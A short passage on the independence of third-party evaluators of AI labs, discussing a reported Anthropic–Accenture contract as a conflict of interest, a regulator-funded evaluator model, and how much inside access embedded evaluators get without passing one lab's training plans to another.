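Anthropic's reported $1 billion contract with Accenture is a more direct conflict of interest than any of METR's ties, because the company under examination pays the examiner. A regulator that chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on all the labs would remove most of the problem.

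Evaluators' independence also depends on what they can see. In his November essay, Amodei says that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The labs have a fair reason for caution, since an evaluator working at both Harrow and Thorne would know when each planned to train its next model. Passing that information between them could help them coordinate, even if she didn't mean to. Evaluators therefore need wide access inside each lab and a strict duty not to tell one lab about another's plans.
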